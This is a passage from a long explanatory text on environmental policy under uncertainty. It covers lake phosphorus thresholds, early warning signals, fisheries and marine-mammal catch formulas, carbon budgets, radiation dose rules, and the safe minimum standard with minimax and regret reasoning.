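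Staying at the current level carries no further risk when a crossing is visible at once, but that assurance is lost when the crossing shows only later. In another standard kind of model, a given stock carries the same risk every year, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. Crépin and Nævdal found that with inertia, the probability of an eventual catastrophe can be anything from 0 to 1 and can depend on the path the system took to its present state.

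Phosphorus in farm soils is an example of such a lag. If 10 tonnes are already in the soils around the lake and will wash in whatever the farms do, the farms have to stop adding phosphorus when the lake holds 70 tonnes for it to end up at 80. A cap that counts only what has reached the water will be exceeded by the amount still in the soils. That amount is easy to subtract if it can be measured, but when nobody measures the stress, the case for a lower limit rests on a guess about how much is still to come.

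### Committing before the doubts set in

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a decision-maker for whom both conditions for fatalism hold: the stock never falls, and a catastrophe ends all benefits whatever its size. Crossing the threshold raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from zero to a fixed level, and nobody sees the crossing happen.

Even when a crossing shows only later, the best plan is quite cautious, because the threshold may still lie ahead. One numerical example has two possible thresholds, one at zero, which the decision-maker has already crossed at the start, and one at a total of 10. A decision-maker who ignored the future would add 2 units to the total per unit of time, while one who knew that the threshold was at 10 would start at 0.59 and slow down from there.

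Now suppose the decision-maker thinks there is a 90% chance that the threshold was at zero. The best starting pace is 1.85, nearly as fast as if there were nothing left to protect. But if the threshold was at zero, the catastrophe would probably come soon, so each period without one makes it more likely that the threshold is still ahead and that slowing down is worthwhile. By time 4.9, the chance that the threshold was at zero has dropped to about 6%, and from then on the best pace is slower than that of someone who knew all along that it was at 10. The total still reaches 10 sooner, at time 18.3 instead of 24.7, after which the decision-maker goes back to adding 2.

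When the threshold could lie anywhere in a range, fatalism returns as cumulative harm nears the top of that range. By then the decision-maker has almost surely crossed the threshold, so the best pace rises again. Guillouet and Martimort call this the "End-of-Support" effect. A wrong guess about the top of the range would therefore be harmful, because it would let the farms pollute faster while the lake might still be intact.

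The best plan can be written as a rule that sets the pace based only on the total, much like a cumulative limit. But following it takes commitment, because once somebody has departed from the plan, the same total comes with a different history and different beliefs, which the rule no longer fits. In an earlier version, *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2024) considered a series of decision-makers who cannot see whether their predecessors departed from the plan. These decision-makers are too cautious, and their actions are always lower than the best plan requires.

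A different assumption leads to the opposite mistake. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) assumes that each new office-holder sees the current total but has the same fixed belief about the threshold and ignores how long it has been without any sign of a crossing. If that belief overstates the chance that the threshold has already been crossed, office-holders tend to act too freely early on. A temporary cap on early actions, fixed in advance, then improves the outcome, at least when the higher of the two possible thresholds is very near or very far. If the belief understates that chance, a minimum level of activity may do better than a cap.

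The case for committing in advance is therefore strongest where later managers are likely to conclude, wrongly, that it is probably too late anyway. It does not support a general rule that caution is best. For the lake, committing in advance would mean writing down a cap now, along with the evidence that would justify changing it, so that a new owner cannot use a high total as an excuse to continue.

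### Why a lake slows down near its threshold

All these models assume that the system gives no sign of a crossing before the damage arrives. Early warning signals might reveal a crossing sooner, or show the danger while the threshold is still ahead. They are based on the idea that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a threshold like the one in the lake equation.

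A storm that stirs up a little phosphorus pushes the lake away from its equilibrium. The lake sheds some of the extra phosphorus but also recycles some of it. When the load is low, shedding far outweighs recycling and the lake returns quickly. As the load rises, recycling responds more strongly to each disturbance and cancels more of the shedding, so the lake recovers more slowly. Ecologists call this *critical slowing down*. At the threshold, the two balance exactly and the lake no longer returns.

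Slow recovery affects a series of measurements in two ways. The effects of one storm remain when the next arrives, so they add up and increase the *variance*, the spread of the measurements around their average. The lake also changes less between measurements, so neighbouring measurements become more alike, which means their *autocorrelation* rises. The table gives both for the lake equation with small random disturbances of constant strength. The last column is the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart.

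| Load (threshold 0.1021) | Time to get over half of a disturbance | Variance, relative to no load | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.09 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 11.6 | 10 | 0.94 |

Most of the increase in variance comes near the threshold. Halfway there, it has risen by only 50%, which would be hard to notice in a real lake.

### Why the signals often fail

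The same equation can produce a false alarm. If the lake sheds phosphorus a little faster, with *b* at 0.7 instead of 0.6, it has no threshold and responds smoothly to any load. Its recovery still slows much more around a load of 0.15, where the variance is about fourteen times what it was with no load, and then speeds up again as the load rises further. Somebody watching these signals would wrongly expect a collapse. Stormier weather can also raise the variance without any change in the lake.

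A crossing can also come without warning. A lake whose load jumps from 0.05 to 0.11 in one season spends no time near the threshold, so the warning signals don't build up. A single large shock, like the hurricane at Lake Apopka, can push a lake over a threshold even while small disturbances still die away.

Slow recovery also makes the signals harder to measure, because each measurement resembles its neighbours and so adds less new information. At a load of 0.05, a hundred measurements taken one unit of time apart provide about as much information about the variance as 38 independent ones. At 0.10, they provide only as much as about six. Longer records help only if the load stays roughly constant while people collect them, but people need a warning when the load is changing.

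Using the signals to estimate *where* the threshold lies, or when the system will reach it, is harder still. Suppose an observer has measured the lake's recovery rate perfectly at loads of 0.05 and 0.09 and extends a straight line through the two rates to zero. The line puts the threshold at 0.118, well past its true position, because the recovery rate falls faster and faster near the threshold. A curve suited to this type of threshold gives 0.098, which is much closer and errs on the safe side. But the observer has to know in advance that the lake has a threshold of this type, and the case with *b* at 0.7 shows how similar a lake without one can look. With real, noisy measurements, the range of possible answers would be much wider.

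These difficulties are consistent with the poor results that O'Brien and colleagues got from real lakes. If variance and autocorrelation rise in a lake already thought to be at risk, it is reasonable to stop sooner. But a lake can cross its threshold without such a rise, so not seeing one is a poor reason to continue.

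## Calculating a safety margin

A manager who cannot rely on warning signals has to leave a safety margin in advance. Fisheries agencies, wildlife agencies and climate scientists routinely calculate one with formulas that convert the uncertainty in an estimate into a number of tonnes or animals. Scientists describe how far off the estimate might be, somebody chooses an acceptable chance of crossing the threshold, and the margin is calculated from the two. Unlike the stopping rule for the lake, these formulas do not use an estimate of the loss.

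### From an estimate to a catch limit

On the US Pacific coast, scientists first estimate an *overfishing limit* for each fish stock. This is the year's catch that would result from fishing at the rate expected to give the largest sustainable yield. Exceeding the limit for one year does not necessarily do lasting damage, unlike crossing the lake's threshold, but years of overfishing deplete the stock.

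Since a change in federal law in 2006, regional councils have had to set annual catch limits that allow for scientific uncertainty. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, describe the method that the Pacific council adopted. It treats the error in the estimate as proportional, so the true limit is as likely to be half the estimate as double it. More exactly, the logarithm of the true limit follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate, with standard deviation σ. The council then chooses P*, the chance it will accept that the permitted catch exceeds the true limit:

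permitted catch = estimated limit × exp(σ · z)

Here *z* is the normal quantile of P*, the point on a standard bell curve with a share P* of the area to its left. *z* is 0 when P* is 0.5, −0.126 when P* is 0.45 and −0.674 when P* is 0.25.

Suppose the estimate is 1,000 tonnes and σ is 0.36. If P* is 0.45, σ times *z* is −0.045, and the exponential of that is 0.956, so the permitted catch is 956 tonnes. If P* is 0.25, the permitted catch is 784 tonnes. The table gives the permitted catch in tonnes for other values.

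| Accepted chance of exceeding the true limit (P*) | σ = 0.36 | σ = 0.72 | σ = 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 956 | 913 | 834 |
| 0.40 | 913 | 833 | 694 |
| 0.25 | 784 | 615 | 379 |
| 0.05 | 553 | 306 | 94 |

The council initially set σ at 0.36 for stocks with plenty of data, 0.72 for those with less and 1.44 for those with little. It chose a P* of 0.45 for the first group and mostly 0.40 for the others, so its best-studied stocks got a margin of only 4%. The final catch limit can be lower still, for example to rebuild a depleted stock. The limit covers all deaths from fishing, including those of fish that boats throw back or researchers catch.

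### How large is σ?

A stock assessment includes an estimate of its own error, but that estimate is calculated as if the assessment's assumptions were correct. Ralston and colleagues compared 81 assessments of 17 stocks to measure how much the results change when other scientists reassess the same stock with new data and different assumptions. The assessments' own error estimates averaged 18%, while the spread between assessments of the same stock was 37%, which corresponds to a σ of 0.36.

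Pacific whiting is among the best-studied of these fish, yet estimates of its 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes across fifteen assessments. The latest assessment of the shortspine thornyhead gave an error of just 9%, although estimates for this fish varied more between successive assessments than those for any other stock.

Even 0.36 was meant as a minimum, because it leaves out errors in forecasting the stock and estimating the best fishing rate, as well as effects of climate. For poorly studied stocks, the council's scientists doubled or quadrupled the figure. They based these increases on their agreement that less data could not mean less uncertainty, not on measurements.

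The scientists have since raised σ. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Agenda Item D.5.a NMFS Report 1* (2019) describes higher values that also grow with each year after an assessment. Readers can calculate the current values from the limits in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026). For sablefish, the estimated overfishing limit for 2027 is 14,935 tonnes and the permitted catch is 13,964 tonnes. If P* is 0.45, the highest value the council's rules allow, σ is about 0.54. For 2028, when the assessment will be a year older, σ is about 0.58. For Pacific cod, a stock with little data, the margin has grown from 31% in 2011 to 40%. If P* is still 0.40, σ has risen from 1.44 to about 2.

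The same document shows how small these margins are compared with some changes in the estimates. The estimated overfishing limit for sablefish in 2027 is 62% lower than the 2025 limit of 39,085 tonnes. The permitted catch in 2025 was 6.5% below that year's limit, but more than twice the 2027 limit. Fish stocks change, so this does not prove that the old estimate was wrong or that boats overfished in 2025. Some estimates also rose, such as the one for bocaccio, a rockfish. Still, a 6.5% margin gives little protection against an error anywhere near as large as the drop for sablefish.

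### A margin above a minimum

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the North Atlantic, applies the same arithmetic to the size of the stock. The danger now lies below a certain level, so the margin goes upwards. Blim is the size of the spawning stock below which reproduction is likely to suffer, and Bpa is the precautionary level above it:

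Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

The number 1.645 is the 95% quantile of the standard normal distribution. As Magnusson explains in the manual for a software package that calculates these levels, a stock estimated to be at or above Bpa has at least a 95% chance of being above Blim. If Blim is 1,000 tonnes, Bpa is 1,390 tonnes when σ is 0.2 and 1,808 tonnes when σ is 0.36.

A 5% risk is much stricter than the Pacific council's 45%. That is reasonable if falling below Blim is worse than one year of overfishing, because a stock that reproduces poorly may not recover by itself. But the ICES formula takes σ from the standard error of the latest stock estimate, and on the Pacific coast that kind of error was half the real spread. Underestimating σ matters more when the accepted risk is lower. If an assessment gives 0.18 when the true σ is 0.36, a stock estimated to be exactly at Bpa has a 21% chance of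 being below Blim, not 5%. The same mistake would raise the Pacific council's risk only from 45% to about 47%.

The formula also assumes that Blim is known. At an ICES workshop in 2022, scientists disagreed over a proposal to simplify its definition. The proposal would have set Blim at a fraction of the unfished stock size for about two thirds of fully assessed stocks. One concern was that small populations may reproduce less well than scientists had thought, so the real danger level could be different.

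### One cap on deaths from every cause

In 1994 the US Congress applied similar reasoning to whales, dolphins and seals. NOAA Fisheries defines the *potential biological removal* as the largest number of animals, not counting natural deaths, that people can remove from a population while still letting it stay at or recover to its optimum size. This limit covers deaths and serious injuries from all human causes together, including fishing gear, ship strikes, naval sonar and subsistence hunting, so even a cause that kills only a few animals uses up part of it.

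Taylor, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals*, give the formula:

cap = minimum population × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

The minimum population is roughly the 20th percentile of the estimate, so the true population has about an 80% chance of being larger. The recovery factor ranges from 0.1 to 1 and defaults to 0.1 for endangered species.

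Suppose a survey finds 10,000 dolphins, with a standard error of 30%. That corresponds to a σ of 0.29, and the 20% quantile of the normal distribution is −0.84, so the minimum population is about 7,800. If the population can grow by at most 4% a year, half of that is 2%, or 156 animals. A recovery factor of 0.5 makes the cap 78 deaths a year, and the default factor for endangered species makes it 16. If the standard error were 60%, the cap of 78 would drop to 63, so fishing fleets can benefit from a more precise survey.

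This cap is annual, so it allows 780 deaths over ten years. An annual cap makes sense because dolphins breed and replace the losses. If a harm does not wear off, an annual cap limits only how fast the total rises, as with the allowances for the hundred farms.

Ralston and colleagues credit the method to Wade, who tested it in 1998 on simulated populations that lost exactly the permitted number of animals each year. At least 95% of the populations had to pass each of two tests. Populations that started at the size where they grow fastest had to be at or above that size after 20 years, and populations that started at 30% of the number their habitat could support had to reach the fastest-growing size within 100 years. Using the 20th percentile was enough to pass both tests for whales and dolphins with a maximum growth rate of 4%, and for seals and sea lions with a rate of 12%. When Wade added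 plausible biases to the data, a recovery factor of 0.5 was enough to pass both. The percentile therefore protects against random errors in the count, and the recovery factor protects against errors that all go the same way.

Managers can learn more from testing a rule like this than from the formula alone, because a test shows what happens to the animals over decades when the data are poor. According to *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018), fisheries scientists increasingly compare whole strategies in simulations. Because they try only a limited set of strategies, they can use much more complex models than they could if they searched for the best possible policy. The results still depend on whether the simulated errors resemble the real ones.

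### Carbon budgets

A carbon budget is a cumulative limit, unlike the yearly cap on dolphin deaths. It works because long-term warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a central estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The calculation for 1.5°C starts from 1.24°C, the average human-caused warming over 2016–2025. Setting aside another 0.10°C for future warming from other gases and particles leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that allows about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of that period. The world has already emitted most of this, and after a small allowance for effects such as thawing permafrost, about 130 billion tonnes remain at the start of 2026.

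That figure gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, because each tonne may cause more warming than the central estimate. A better chance requires a smaller budget:

| Chance of staying below the temperature | Budget for 1.5°C (billion tonnes) | Years at 2025 emissions | Budget for 2°C (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 210 | 5.0 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 3.1 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 1.9 | 860 |
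| 83% | 30 | 0.7 | 690 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.2 | 600 |

Raising the chance of staying within the limit from 50% to 83% cuts the remaining budget by 77% for 1.5°C but only 34% for 2°C. The uncertainty about warming per tonne applies to past emissions too, so a safety margin takes a larger share of the remaining budget as total emissions approach the limit. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, the world would use up the 83% budget for 1.5°C by about September 2026.

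In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the budget for an even chance at about 500 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2020. It has since fallen by roughly 370 billion tonnes, and Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 billion of that to emissions. Most of the rest, about 100 billion tonnes, comes from a revised estimate of how much warming will appear as air pollution falls, since some pollution particles cool the planet. That revision removed nearly as much as the whole remaining budget.

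The percentages in the table cover only the uncertainty in how quickly warming responds to carbon dioxide. The budget could also be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how far emissions of other gases fall, and that is more than the central budget for 1.5°C. When Forster and colleagues include uncertainty about warming still to come from past emissions, other gases and feedbacks, some budgets for a high chance of staying below 1.5°C become negative. In those cases, the world would have to remove carbon dioxide to return to 1.5°C even if emissions stopped today.

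The 1.5°C limit is a goal that governments chose, not a natural threshold like the level at which a lake turns murky. The margin in a carbon budget allows for uncertainty about how much warming each tonne causes, but not for the possibility that a threshold lies below 1.5°C, as the threshold for warm-water coral reefs probably does.

### What the formulas leave to judgement

Ralston and colleagues present σ as a technical matter for scientists and P* as a policy decision. This division is useful because it stops anyone from hiding a dislike of low quotas inside the estimate of uncertainty, and it makes the policy choice visible. For example, the Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) includes a group of stocks for which that council may accept a 50% risk of overfishing, which leaves no safety margin, or a lower risk of 40 or 30%.

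However, the formula does not help anyone choose P*. Like any other way of picking a limit, it implies a value for the loss without stating it. In the lake example with visible crossings, a P* of 45% gives a limit of 72.5 tonnes, which is best only if the loss is 27.5. A practical advantage of the formula is that people who would never agree on that value may still agree on a percentage, but they may not notice what value the percentage implies.

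The division is also less clear than it sounds, because estimating σ involves judgement too. Ralston and colleagues tried three ways of measuring the spread between assessments, which gave average values of 0.31, 0.34 and 0.38. The range of defensible values is much wider for poorly studied stocks. When σ is large, the choice of P* largely determines the catch limit. With σ at 2 and an estimate of 1,000 tonnes, a P* of 0.45 permits a catch of 778 tonnes, while a P* of 0.05 permits 37 tonnes.

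Some harms may be too uncertain for the method to be of much use. Williams (2016) used the potential biological removal as a stand-in for a limit on pressures that weaken marine mammals without killing them, such as a loss of prey. With every source of uncertainty included, predictions of the combined effect can range from negligible to catastrophic. A formula will still produce a limit from that range, but the limit will mostly reflect the chosen probability.

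All of these calculations also assume that the model has the right general form. An error estimate from Carpenter's linear lake model, for example, would show how precisely the line fits but would not reveal a threshold. Comparing assessments by different teams catches some of these errors, but not those that all the teams share. The planetary boundaries method instead relies on experts to judge a zone of uncertainty, which avoids false precision but makes the margin harder to check.

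Finally, someone has to adopt the calculated limit. On the Pacific coast, only the council's scientific committee can set the permitted catch, and the council's final limit cannot exceed it. In the European Union, ICES gives advice, the European Commission proposes catch limits and national ministers decide. ClientEarth's *Linking the law to biological reference points used in scientific advice* notes that people often reach different conclusions about which catch figures the law requires. If ministers can negotiate the limit upwards, they may remove even a well-calculated margin.

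### When every dose counts

Radiation protection has long assumed that no dose is completely safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed US rule from July 2026, explains that the current standards are based on the assumptions that the chance of cancer rises linearly with dose, with no threshold, and that a smaller dose makes cancer less likely but not less severe. Other injuries, such as radiation burns, occur only above a threshold dose, so a limit below that dose can prevent them.

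The methods in this section would work for radiation burns, but if cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose, there is no threshold from which to measure a margin. One unit of radiation to each of a million people would then cause as many cancers on average as 100 units to each of 10,000 people. Each unit would do the same expected harm regardless of the dose already received, so the only way to set a limit would be to compare that harm with the cost of avoiding it.

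US rules have therefore combined a maximum dose, which Fortune (2026) gives as 100 millirem a year for the general public, with a requirement that operators keep doses below that maximum "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Even the maximum allows some risk, so it is not a supposedly safe level with a margin below it. In 1991, the commission set the limit for workers so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries.

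The proposed rule would keep the maximum doses and drop ALARA, which the commission considers too subjective and too cautious at very low doses. Operators would instead have to take stricter measures as doses approach the limit. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA and that the commission expected to finish its own rule within months. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Fortune that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases.

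The proposal is hard to reconcile with the commission's model. FYI, the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics, reports that the commission would keep using the no-threshold model, under which a dose just below the limit carries nearly the same risk as one just above it. Without ALARA, operators would have less reason to reduce doses that are already below the limit. Scientists at a public meeting in July 2025 disagreed about whether the model holds at low doses. If low doses are in fact harmless, ALARA has made operators pay for reductions that protect nobody. But letting doses rise towards the limit would cause additional cancers if the model is right, though nobody could tell which cancers the radiation had caused.

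## Safe minimum standards and the precautionary principle

The formulas for fish and dolphins need a distribution of possible errors, and the stopping rule for the lake needs odds for each position of the threshold. When nobody can defend such numbers, treating every possibility as equally likely is an easy substitute, but the result can be arbitrary because it depends on how the possibilities are divided. Bishop and Scott illustrate this in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics* with a dam that will cool a river. A fish downstream cannot spawn if the water becomes too cold. If the two possibilities are extinction and survival, each gets a probability of one half. But the fish could survive in two ways. The water might stay warm enough, or the dam might change the flow of sediment and create new spawning grounds in warmer water. Counting these separately gives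 three possibilities and lowers the probability of extinction to one third.

Some economists have therefore looked for ways to set a limit from the possible outcomes alone, without their odds.

### Staying out of the critical zone

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the *safe minimum standard* in his 1952 book *Resource Conservation*. It applies to renewable resources, such as species and groundwater basins, that have a *critical zone*, a range in which further decline becomes uneconomical to reverse. The standard is a rule to keep the resource above that zone. Seidl and Tisdell (2000) returned to the book in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* because they thought later writers had neglected much of it.

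A safe minimum standard for a resource also limits whatever threatens it. In the lake example, the danger begins at 50 tonnes, so the standard is a cap of 50 tonnes. The scientist who thinks the threshold is probably near 100 tonnes can't change the cap unless she can rule out the lower thresholds.

The word "uneconomical" matters in this definition. If a lake turns murky at 80 tonnes and clears only at 28, people could in principle remove the 52 tonnes in between, but they may never be willing to pay for it. Ciriacy-Wantrup thought the point of no return depends on technology, people's wants and their institutions as well as on biology, so cheaper dredging would move it.

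He also thought it was usually impractical to define the standard as a single quantity, and preferred to prescribe conservation practices that keep the resource out of danger. Such practices suit a pasture with a fixed number of herders, but for a cumulative harm they have the same weakness as a limit on each farm, because newcomers can still increase the total.

Ciriacy-Wantrup expected the standard to be cheap in most cases, as long as the threat was man-made and people acted before the situation was desperate. Saving a species, for example, requires keeping only a remnant population. Paying a small, known cost to avoid a loss of unknown size is much like buying fire insurance. Seidl and Tisdell doubt that the costs are still small, because conservation problems in the 1950s were mostly local. Delay also raises the cost. A carbon limit adopted in 1952 would have left decades for adjustment,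 but little of the carbon budget for 1.5°C now remains.

### Bishop's exception

The economist Richard Bishop made the standard widely known with *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978). He started from the *minimax* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Under this rule, society preserves a species unless doing so costs more than the largest loss that extinction could bring.

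Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, explained what was wrong with applying the rule strictly. If the worst possible loss from the extinction of the California condor were $300 million, society would have to spend up to $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely that loss was. People do not behave like this when they drive cars or buy insurance. The rule also requires knowing the worst possible loss, and nobody can list every use a species might turn out to have. Bishop therefore added an exception, which was to avoid extinction unless the social costs of doing so are "unacceptably large".

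About 50 condors were left at the time, and their last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas. Bishop estimated that protecting the birds would cost society about $3 million a year in forgone benefits. He thought this was probably too high, and he had not yet subtracted gains such as better hiking. The estimate was perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. Bishop considered it a small sacrifice for the country. But he held that an economist could only put the figure in perspective, and that society had to decide whether to pay it.

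### Insurance or a lottery ticket

The minimax rule has a deeper problem than being too cautious. Suppose preserving a species costs 10, and 100 is at stake if the species turns out to be important.

This can be described as insurance. If an ecosystem depends on the species, losing it would cause damage of 100, and if not, losing it would cause none. Preserving it costs 10 either way. The worst possible loss is 10 if the species is preserved and 100 if it isn't, so the minimax choice is to preserve it.

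The species could also be like a lottery ticket. Nobody depends on it today, but it may one day provide a cure worth 100. Preserving it brings either a loss of 10 or a net gain of 90, and letting it go extinct brings no gain or loss. The worst losses are now 10 and zero, so the minimax choice is to let it go extinct. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, considered two such games equally plausible and concluded that game theory could not justify the standard, which helped to undermine Bishop's own earlier argument.

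| Game and choice | Result if the species is unimportant | Result if it is important | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance: preserve | −10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Insurance: let it go | 0 | −100 | −100 | 90 |
| Lottery: preserve | −10 | +90 | −10 | 10 |
| Lottery: let it go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The two games differ only in that both results in the "important" column are 100 higher in the lottery. In either game, if the species is important, preserving it leaves people 90 better off than letting it go. It seems odd for the choice to depend on a bonus that people receive whatever they choose.

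*Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard* (Palmini, 1999) objects to the minimax rule partly for this reason and partly because the rule ignores what people lose by choosing wrongly. It proposes minimising the largest *regret* instead. Regret is the difference between what people get and what they would have got from the best choice, had they known the facts. They regret the 10 they spent if they preserve a species that proves unimportant, and 90 if they let an important one go extinct. These figures are the same in both games, so the regret rule favours preservation in both.

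Under minimax regret, the choice still depends on what society gives up by preserving the species. Preserving it at a cost of C risks a regret of C, and letting it go risks a regret of 100 − C, so the rule favors preservation only when C is below 50. Someone who gave each possibility a 50% chance and compared averages would make the same choice. In the insurance game, minimax favors preservation at any cost below 100, as if the disaster were certain. Both rules therefore lead to the same choices as particular odds would, although neither requires anyone to state those odds.

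Seidl and Tisdell doubted that Palmini had successfully defended the standard, because people can still dispute which rule to use, and calculating regret still requires a value for the uncertain loss. Bishop and Scott defend worst-case reasoning with a result by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, who set out four conditions for rational choice when the odds are completely unknown. Arrow and Hurwicz found that such choices depend only on the best and worst possible outcomes. Worst-case reasoning is therefore rational by their conditions, but so is choosing by the best possible outcome, so the result does not favour caution.

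### Where the two rules put the lake's limit

Suppose again that each tonne of phosphorus is worth 1, that crossing the threshold is detected immediately, and that the farms then stop adding phosphorus. The minimax limit is 50 tonnes regardless of the size of the loss, the same as when the owner planned for the worst distribution.

A rule based on regret also counts what the owner gives up by stopping too soon. A limit of 50 tonnes risks a regret of 50, because the threshold might have been just below 100. A higher limit risks crossing the threshold, and the regret is then the loss from crossing. If that loss is 20, the largest regret falls to 20 at a limit of 80 tonnes and stays there for any higher limit, so 80 is the most cautious of the equally good choices. If the loss is 60, any limit above 50 risks a regret of 60, so the owner stops at 50. Both limits, 80 and 50, match those from the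 stopping rule with equal odds.

| Possible positions of the threshold | Rule | Limit if crossing costs 20 | Limit if crossing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 tonnes | Smallest worst loss | 50 | 50 |
| 50 to 100 tonnes | Smallest regret | 80 | 50 |
| 50 to 150 tonnes | Smallest worst loss | 50 | 50 |
| 50 to 150 tonnes | Smallest regret | 130 | 90 |

The minimax limit depends only on the lowest total at which the lake might turn. The regret limit also depends on the highest, which makes it easy to abuse. Farms that want a higher limit need only show that nobody can exclude a threshold of 150 tonnes, not that the lake is robust. A regulator can at least base the lower figure on lakes that have already turned.

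### When ordinary optimisation gives the same answer

Many economists distrusted the safe minimum standard because its supporters had not derived it from the usual aim of maximising welfare. Margolis and Nævdal (2004; journal version 2008) showed in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems* that it does follow from that aim under certain conditions.

In their model there is no danger until the stock of pollution passes a known edge. Beyond the edge a catastrophe may strike at any time, and its yearly chance rises with the distance past the edge. Passing the edge therefore does no damage in itself. In the simplest version, the best policy is to go up to the edge and stop there for good if

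A ≥ k + r(r + w)m / s

Here *A* is the yearly loss after a catastrophe, *k* is the yearly cost of holding the stock at the edge, and *m* is the cost of the last unit of restraint. The discount rate is *r*, and *w* is the share of the stock that disappears naturally each year. The most important quantity is *s*, which is how much the first unit beyond the edge raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

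Suppose a lake's edge is at 50 tonnes of phosphorus and the lake loses 10% of its phosphorus a year. The farms want to release 10 tonnes a year but must cut back to 5 to hold the lake at 50. Let the yearly cost of cutting be half the square of the cut, which makes *k* 12.5 and *m* 5, and let the discount rate be 5%. If each tonne past the edge adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of catastrophe, stopping at the edge is best when a catastrophe would cost at least 16.25 a year. If each tonne adds 0.1 percentage points, the catastrophe would have to cost at least 50 a year.

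A manager can use this condition without knowing *A* or *s* exactly. If the lowest defensible values of both satisfy it, the true values do too. Calculating the best path into the risky range would require knowing much more. The condition also helps define Bishop's exception, because the manager can compare the cost of the standard with the lowest defensible estimate of the loss. A cost above that estimate is not necessarily too high, since the true loss may be larger.

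The standard fails if the danger sets in gradually. As *s* approaches zero, the loss needed to justify stopping grows without limit, so it is always worth taking some risk. This is a serious problem when the edge is unknown. Margolis and Nævdal suggest putting the standard at the edge's lowest possible position and averaging the risk over all positions. But if the edge is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 tonnes, a lake at 51 has probably not reached it. The average risk therefore rises very slowly at first, with an *s* of zero at 50 tonnes, and there is no longer a case for stopping exactly there. Under the stopping rule, the best limit was likewise above 50 tonnes, even for a large loss, when the threshold was most likely near 100.

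Ordinary optimisation therefore supports a cap at the lowest possible threshold only when the danger begins abruptly there. Laws can create an abrupt danger even where pollution makes the air worse only gradually. Margolis and Nævdal give the example of the US Clean Air Act, under which local authorities risk losing control of economic development policy if pollution passes a federal limit. Such an authority has good reason to keep pollution just below the limit.

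### Who decides that a cost is unacceptable?

Bishop does not specify the most important number in his exception, which is how high the cost of preservation must be to justify development. By his own account, cost-benefit analysis can come close to the safe minimum standard. Krutilla and Fisher, whose model showed the value of waiting before developing wild land, would also give preservation the benefit of the doubt. They would allow development only if its measurable advantage was so large that the unmeasured benefits of preservation could not outweigh it. In practice, an official following Bishop might never disagree with one following Krutilla and Fisher, so a critic could fairly ask what the safe minimum standard adds.

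On one view, a safe minimum standard puts the burden of proof on those who want to relax it and takes the decision out of routine cost-benefit analysis. Bishop and Scott quote Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, who wanted an "extraordinary decision process" before anyone could relax the standard. In routine cost-benefit analysis, giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain. Randall and Farmer's proposal would rule out such trades, although society could still decide to give up some biodiversity after a serious debate. Bishop and Scott call the standard a "soft constraint" and suggest using it to work out what full protection would cost the present generation.

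Estimates of what is at stake do not resolve the question either. Bishop and Scott report that the economists David Simpson and Amy Craft valued one additional species at about $33,000 for drug research, and the loss of a quarter of all species at $111 billion, or 0.01% of projected world output. Many preservation projects would look too expensive at those values, but the estimates cover only medicines, and Simpson and Craft found in a follow-up paper that the value of a species depended heavily on the model and its assumptions.

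The next difficulty is deciding whose costs count. Seidl and Tisdell cite the economist Ulrich Hampicke, who argued that in many conservation disputes in developing countries, the cost is unacceptable only because the people who would bear it are poor, and that a fairer distribution of wealth would remove the objection. In the lake example, a cap of 50 tonnes might bankrupt the ten poorest farms while costing the other ninety very little. That is a reason to compensate the ten farms rather than raise the cap. Neumayer (1998), in *Preserving natural capital in a world of uncertainty and scarce financial resources*, leaves the choice to democratic decision, since science cannot determine how much risk a society should accept. However, future generations cannot vote, and they bear most of the loss if the decision is wrong.

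The exception does make the rule ineffective if the people who profit from the harm can invoke it case by case. Fifty one-tonne exemptions, each adding little risk, would take the lake from 50 tonnes to 100. For a cumulative limit, somebody other than the farms must compare the total cost of keeping the cap with the total risk of raising it.

### The precautionary principle

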